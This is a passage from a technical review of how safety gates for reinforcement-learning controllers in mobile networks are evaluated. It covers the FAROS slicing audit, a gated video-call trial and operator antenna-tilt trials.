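| Trusted rule alone | – | – | 0 | 7.00 |

The strict gate allows no violations, but the agent controls only 1% of decisions and adds almost nothing to the reward. An operator whose contract allows no violations would do better to run the rule alone and not pay for the agent. If the contract allows two violations in 1,000 decisions, the selective gate is clearly the best choice.

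Whether a test finds zero unsafe actions also depends on its length. If one executed action in 1,000 is unsafe, a test of 500 independent actions has about a 61% chance of finding none.

False blocks are the hardest of these to measure, because nobody sees what a blocked action would have done. In a simulator, researchers can copy the state and run the blocked action on the copy. On a live network, an operator can run the gate on the existing controller's actions without blocking any of them. The network still applies every action, so any action that the gate flags but that does no harm is a false block. This test provides little information about missed harms, because an established controller rarely does anything as bad as an exploring agent might.

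Evaluators should also judge safety from measurements, or with a model that the gate does not use. If they use the gate's own latency model to label actions as unsafe, the results will not show that model's prediction errors.

### FAROS, an audit of proposals and executed actions

In *FAROS*, Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) recorded both the proposed and the executed actions of a simulated slicing controller for O-RAN. The controller has three agents, each responsible for one group of traffic. At each step, an agent can keep its settings, raise its resources by 10%, cut them by 10%, or switch to another scheduler, the program that decides which users transmit next. It can also combine the switch with a raise or a cut, which makes six possible actions in total.

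The gate uses a forecast of service quality eight steps ahead and a risk score, which rises when a group has few resource blocks or a low modulation and coding setting. A state is risky if the forecast is below about 0.065 or the score is above about 0.443. The gate prohibits resource cuts in risky states and, if recent forecasts have been inaccurate, also prohibits keeping the current settings in those states.

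The gate considers the three actions to which the agent gives the highest probabilities, removes any that are prohibited, and scores the rest:

$$S(a) = \hat R(a) + 0.20\,\log \pi(a \mid s) + 0.15\,G(a)$$

Here R̂ is the predicted result of action a after one step, π is the probability the agent assigns to a, and G is a bonus or penalty that depends on how reliable the forecasts have been. If the agent's proposed action is permitted, the gate replaces it only if another action scores at least 0.015 higher.

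Suppose that in a risky state the agent gives a probability of 0.5 to cutting resources, 0.3 to keeping them and 0.15 to raising them. The gate rules out cutting. Suppose also that keeping has a predicted result of 0.10, a G of −0.4 and a score of −0.20, while raising has a predicted result of 0.25, a G of 0.6 and a score of −0.04. The gate therefore raises the resources, although the agent gave a higher probability to keeping them.

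Eftekhari and colleagues trained ten versions of the agents from different random seeds and then froze them, so the agents did not learn while the gate was checking their actions. Each version ran for ten steps from each of the same 500 starting points, which with three agents gives 150,000 decisions. They chose starting points that were risky, so the rates do not describe ordinary operation.

The gate changed 22.61% of proposals. In risky states, 16.79% of proposals were prohibited resource cuts, but none of the executed actions were. The intervention rate ranged from 13% to 38% across the ten trained versions, so testing only one could have given a very different figure.

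The audit found zero resource cuts in risky states because the gate prohibits them, as the researchers acknowledge. This result confirms that the software enforces its rule, but users could still have poor service after a permitted action. The audit also does not measure how many of the blocked cuts would have been harmless.

### Why interventions are not a count of prevented harm

The gate made most of its changes in the FAROS audit because another action had a higher score, not because the proposed action was prohibited. It changed 33,911 proposals in total, and only 30,114 decisions were in risky states. If the ten versions had similar numbers of risky decisions, about 24,500 of the changes happened in states that were not risky, where the gate prohibits nothing. About 5,000 of the changes blocked a resource cut in a risky state.

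The drop from 16.79% to zero also overstates what the gate prevented. When the same frozen agents ran without a gate, only 6.67% of their actions in risky states were prohibited cuts. The rates differ because the gate changed the course of each run, so the agents faced different states and proposed different actions.

A simpler shield, which only blocks resource cuts in risky states, shows this more clearly. Without any gate, the agents made at most about 10,000 prohibited cuts (6.67% of 150,000 decisions), but the simple shield intervened 33,347 times, possibly because an agent whose cut is blocked faces almost the same situation at the next step and proposes the same cut again. To measure how much harm a gate prevents, researchers therefore have to run the agent with and without it from the same starting points and compare the outcomes.

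Eftekhari and colleagues did make this comparison. Recovery in the following table is the share of initially risky runs that recovered within ten steps:

| Controller | Reward | Prohibited cuts in risky states | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents without a gate | 0.1888 | 6.67% | 65.51% |
| Agents with the simple shield | 0.2465 | 0% | 80.87% |
| Agents with the full gate | 0.2778 | 0% | 90.56% |
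| Fixed rule | 0.3015 | 0% | 97.57% |

The simple shield and the full gate both eliminated prohibited cuts, so a safety count alone would not distinguish them. Recovery was almost 10 percentage points higher with the full gate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 15. Scoring the permitted actions therefore helped considerably, at least in this evaluation.

### Why a fixed rule did better than the gated agents

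The fixed rule has no learned parameters. It adds resources and switches the scheduler if the risk score is high and the forecast is either low or clearly falling. If there is only a milder warning sign, it adds resources, and otherwise it keeps the current settings. The rule earned a higher reward than the agents with the full gate, and its recovery rate was 7 points higher, so Eftekhari and colleagues do not claim that their system is better than simple threshold logic.

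The evaluation favours this rule, so the result does not show that an operator should use it. The rule never cuts resources, and the reward includes no penalty for using them. The three groups of traffic also do not share a fixed total, so all of them can add 10% at the same time. They could not keep doing this in a cell with 100 blocks. The full gate was more balanced, with 40% of its executed actions adding resources and 23% cutting them. A test with a shared limit might reverse the ranking.

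The full gate had an advantage because it predicts the result of each action with the same equations that the evaluation uses to compute what happens next. These equations are assumptions, not measurements of a radio network. For example, they include a penalty of 0.25 on service quality and an increase of 0.60 in risk for a resource cut in a risky state. The gate can therefore predict the harm from such a cut exactly. On a real network its predictions would contain errors, and the gated agents would probably be less safe and perform worse.

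The reward is also a poor guide to service quality because it includes the forecast. In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the forecasts so that they no longer matched the network's state. The average reward rose from 0.281 to 0.320, while recovery fell from 95.3% to 92.5%.

Tests in ns-3, a separate simulator that models individual packets, give some support to the gate's rule. The researchers ran each of the six actions 20 times under matched conditions. The average delay was 86 milliseconds with unchanged settings, 59 with 10% more resources and 119 with 10% fewer, so cutting resources increased delay, as the gate assumes. But the researchers did not run the gate in ns-3. When they weighted the six results by how often the full gate used each action, the gain in throughput was about 0.01 megabits per second, too small to distinguish from zero.

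### How the designs of the main studies compare

Without the comparison to the fixed rule, the increase in recovery from 65.51% to 90.56% in the FAROS results would look like strong evidence for a gated learning agent. A study that omits this comparison can show that a gate improves an agent, but not that the operator needs the agent.

Results also depend on where the test took place and whether the agent was still learning. An agent that explores behind a gate makes more varied mistakes than one that has stopped learning, and a simulator leaves out some of the ways a network can respond. A testbed is closer to a live network because it uses real equipment in a laboratory. *OnRL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the few tests with real users and describes the video-call system that Liu and colleagues later adapted for slicing.

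| Study and task | Setting | Did the agent learn behind the gate? | Was a trusted rule tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumayr and colleagues, antenna tilt | Simulator | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, slicing | Testbed | Yes | Yes |
| Nagib and colleagues, slicing | Simulator | Trained first, then tested | No |
| Hussain and colleagues, radio scheduling | Simulator | Yes | Yes, simple schedulers |
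| Dinh and colleagues, traffic splitting | Two simulators | Yes | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues, server load balancing | Simulator | Yes | Yes, fixed rules |
| Rotman and colleagues, video streaming | Recorded and synthetic network conditions | No | Yes |
| Xia and colleagues, several xApps | Simulator and radio testbed | No learning agents | No |
| Hè and colleagues, three tasks | Simulator and emulator | No | Yes, in two tasks |
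| Eftekhari and colleagues, slicing | Equations driven by recorded traffic | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, video calls | Live video service | Yes | Yes |

Only the studies of Liu and colleagues' slicing testbed and the live video service used real equipment with an agent that was still learning and also tested a trusted rule alone. The testbed's phones were in a metal cage, and the video service is an application, not an operator's network. These studies therefore offer only indirect evidence on the central question of how much harm a gate prevents while an agent learns on a live mobile network.

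The definition of a violation also differs between studies. It can be a late packet, a 100-millisecond window with high average latency, an overloaded link or a prohibited command. A violation rate of 1% in one study is therefore not comparable with 1% in another. Lu and colleagues write that learned controllers for O-RAN still need reproducible benchmarks, among other things.

### A gated agent with real users

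Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in a test version of Taobao Live, an Alibaba video service. The trial lasted a month and covered 151 users and 543 hours of video. Each session used the service's ordinary rule-based controller for the first 10 minutes and the learning agent afterwards. If the delays between packets trended upward, the gate switched control back to Google Congestion Control until the trend ended. Causing such a switch reduced the agent's reward.

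The average stall rate, which measures how often the video froze, was 1.75% with the agent and 2.04% with the rule. Packet loss was also lower with the agent, at 2.90% compared with 3.79%, and video throughput was almost the same. The two controllers always ran in the same order, so anything that tends to change during a session, such as a user leaving home, could have affected the comparison.

The averages combine opposite results for two groups of users. On networks with variable bandwidth, the stall rate fell from 8.23% with the rule to 2.27% with the agent. On stable networks, which made up 63% of the sessions, it rose from 0.14% to 1.13%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent kept testing higher bitrates than a stable connection could carry. The group figures are only a rough guide, because weighting them by each group's share of sessions gives the rule an average stall rate of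 3.1%, not the reported 2.04%.

If "safe" means at least as good as a trusted baseline, the gated agent was not safe on stable networks. The gate was active throughout the trial, so it must have missed many of these stalls or intervened too late to prevent them. An operator could use the rule instead of the agent wherever bandwidth hardly varies.

The trial compared the rule with the agent and gate combined, so it did not measure what the gate contributed. The researchers tested that on a laboratory testbed, because they could not switch off individual parts of the system in the live service. In a one-hour test, adding the gate reduced the stall rate from 2.30% to 0.99% and packet loss from 5.05% to 1.84%, while throughput fell by about 3%. The rule took over 17 times for a total of 28 seconds, or 0.8% of the hour. The benefit is large for so few interventions, but the result comes from a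 single network recording.

*Real-World Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* describes a much larger deployment of a learned video controller, which ran worldwide for a week on Facebook's video platform. According to Zhang and colleagues, that system learned offline, so the deployment does not show how safe it is to let an agent learn during users' sessions.

### Trials by mobile operators

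Antenna tilt control is the best publicly documented use of reinforcement learning on operators' networks. In 2020, Vannella and colleagues wrote that fear of degraded service had kept such agents off real networks. Ericsson now offers operators an rApp, RET Cell Shaper, that uses reinforcement learning to adjust tilt.

Ericsson's *AI*, an undated company article, describes a trial with the operator MásMóvil in Malaga, Spain. An agent first learned in a network simulator, then adjusted the tilt of 127 cells over five weeks and continued to learn from the results. No person checked the changes before the network applied them. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%, and congestion fell almost to zero.

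This shows that an agent can learn on a live network without an obvious drop in average service. The article attributes the approach's safety to simulator training and small changes, and it does not describe a separate gate. It does not report how many proposals were harmful, how many cells got worse, or how the operator's usual tilt rules performed over the same weeks. Ericsson monitored the area's other 140 cells for comparison, but the article does not report how they performed.

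The trial was also too short to detect rare harm reliably. The agent made eight rounds of changes in 127 cells, or at most 1,016 tilt changes. If each change independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a coverage hole, there would be a 36% chance that 1,016 changes caused none.

In a second trial, with Swisscom in southern Switzerland, an agent worked out new transmission power settings for 100 cells entirely on a digital twin. The operator applied the final values to the network, then adjusted the antenna tilt. After two rounds, transmission power was 20% lower and download speeds were 5.5% higher. Users were never exposed to the agent's exploration, so this part of the trial tested the accuracy of the twin rather than the effect of a gate on a learning agent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Common Policy for Antenna Tilt Optimization* (2023) likewise trains its agents offline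 first, to avoid harming the network early in learning.

In *How can AI ensure a smarter and more sustainable future for networks?*, the Norwegian operator Telenor describes an energy-saving agent trained on a digital twin. Preliminary results suggest that the agent could save 3% more energy and let throughput fall below the minimum of 20 megabits per second 17% less often. Telenor had not yet verified these results, and a relative reduction does not show how often violations occurred.

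Larger trials of AI in radio networks in 2026 produced results mainly on speed and efficiency. TelecomTV's *T-Mobile 5G-Advanced network achieves world first with Ericsson AI-RAN innovation* reports that a learned scheduler increased download throughput by up to 15% over older rules on T-Mobile's live network. Orange Spain tested the same kind of Ericsson software on its live network in Madrid in July, according to Telecompaper's *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*. In *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test*, Tomás (2026) describes throughput and coverage gains at AT&T and Verizon. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* reports a throughput gain of up to 20% in a Bell Canada field test, but notes that the press release had no details about the tests.

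These results make it more plausible that learned control can improve a commercial network. But they concern AI features in general, not reinforcement learning agents, and a gain in throughput doesn't measure how many bad actions a gate stopped. Operators may well record such figures privately, but it is hard to find a public trial that reports an agent's unsafe proposals, the gate's interventions and the trusted rule's performance together.

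### How an operator could measure a gate safely

Bilal and colleagues describe a sequence of tests that would produce this evidence with little risk to users. The operator first replays past incidents, giving the agent the real measurements from each one while its actions affect only a simulation. This shows which proposals the gate would have blocked in conditions known to be dangerous. A staged rollout follows, starting with a small part of the live network, called a canary.

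The operator has to decide in advance which limits apply, which measurements will reveal a breach, how to reverse the action, and how quickly. Bilal and colleagues argue that an evaluation does not yet measure safe autonomy if it does not show whether the agent would have rolled back a bad change. For example, an operator could require the urgent slice's allocation to return to 30 blocks within one second of a latency breach. Missing that deadline would then count as a failure, even if the average latency for the day looked good.

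Real incidents are too rare and varied to test every part of a gate, so Bilal and colleagues also recommend creating faults under controlled conditions. On a testbed, the operator could freeze a traffic counter, delay the measurements by two seconds or make the agent propose 20 blocks for the urgent slice. Since the operator knows which proposals are bad, it can easily count the ones the gate lets through. Mixing in good proposals during the same faults would also show which ones the gate wrongly rejects.
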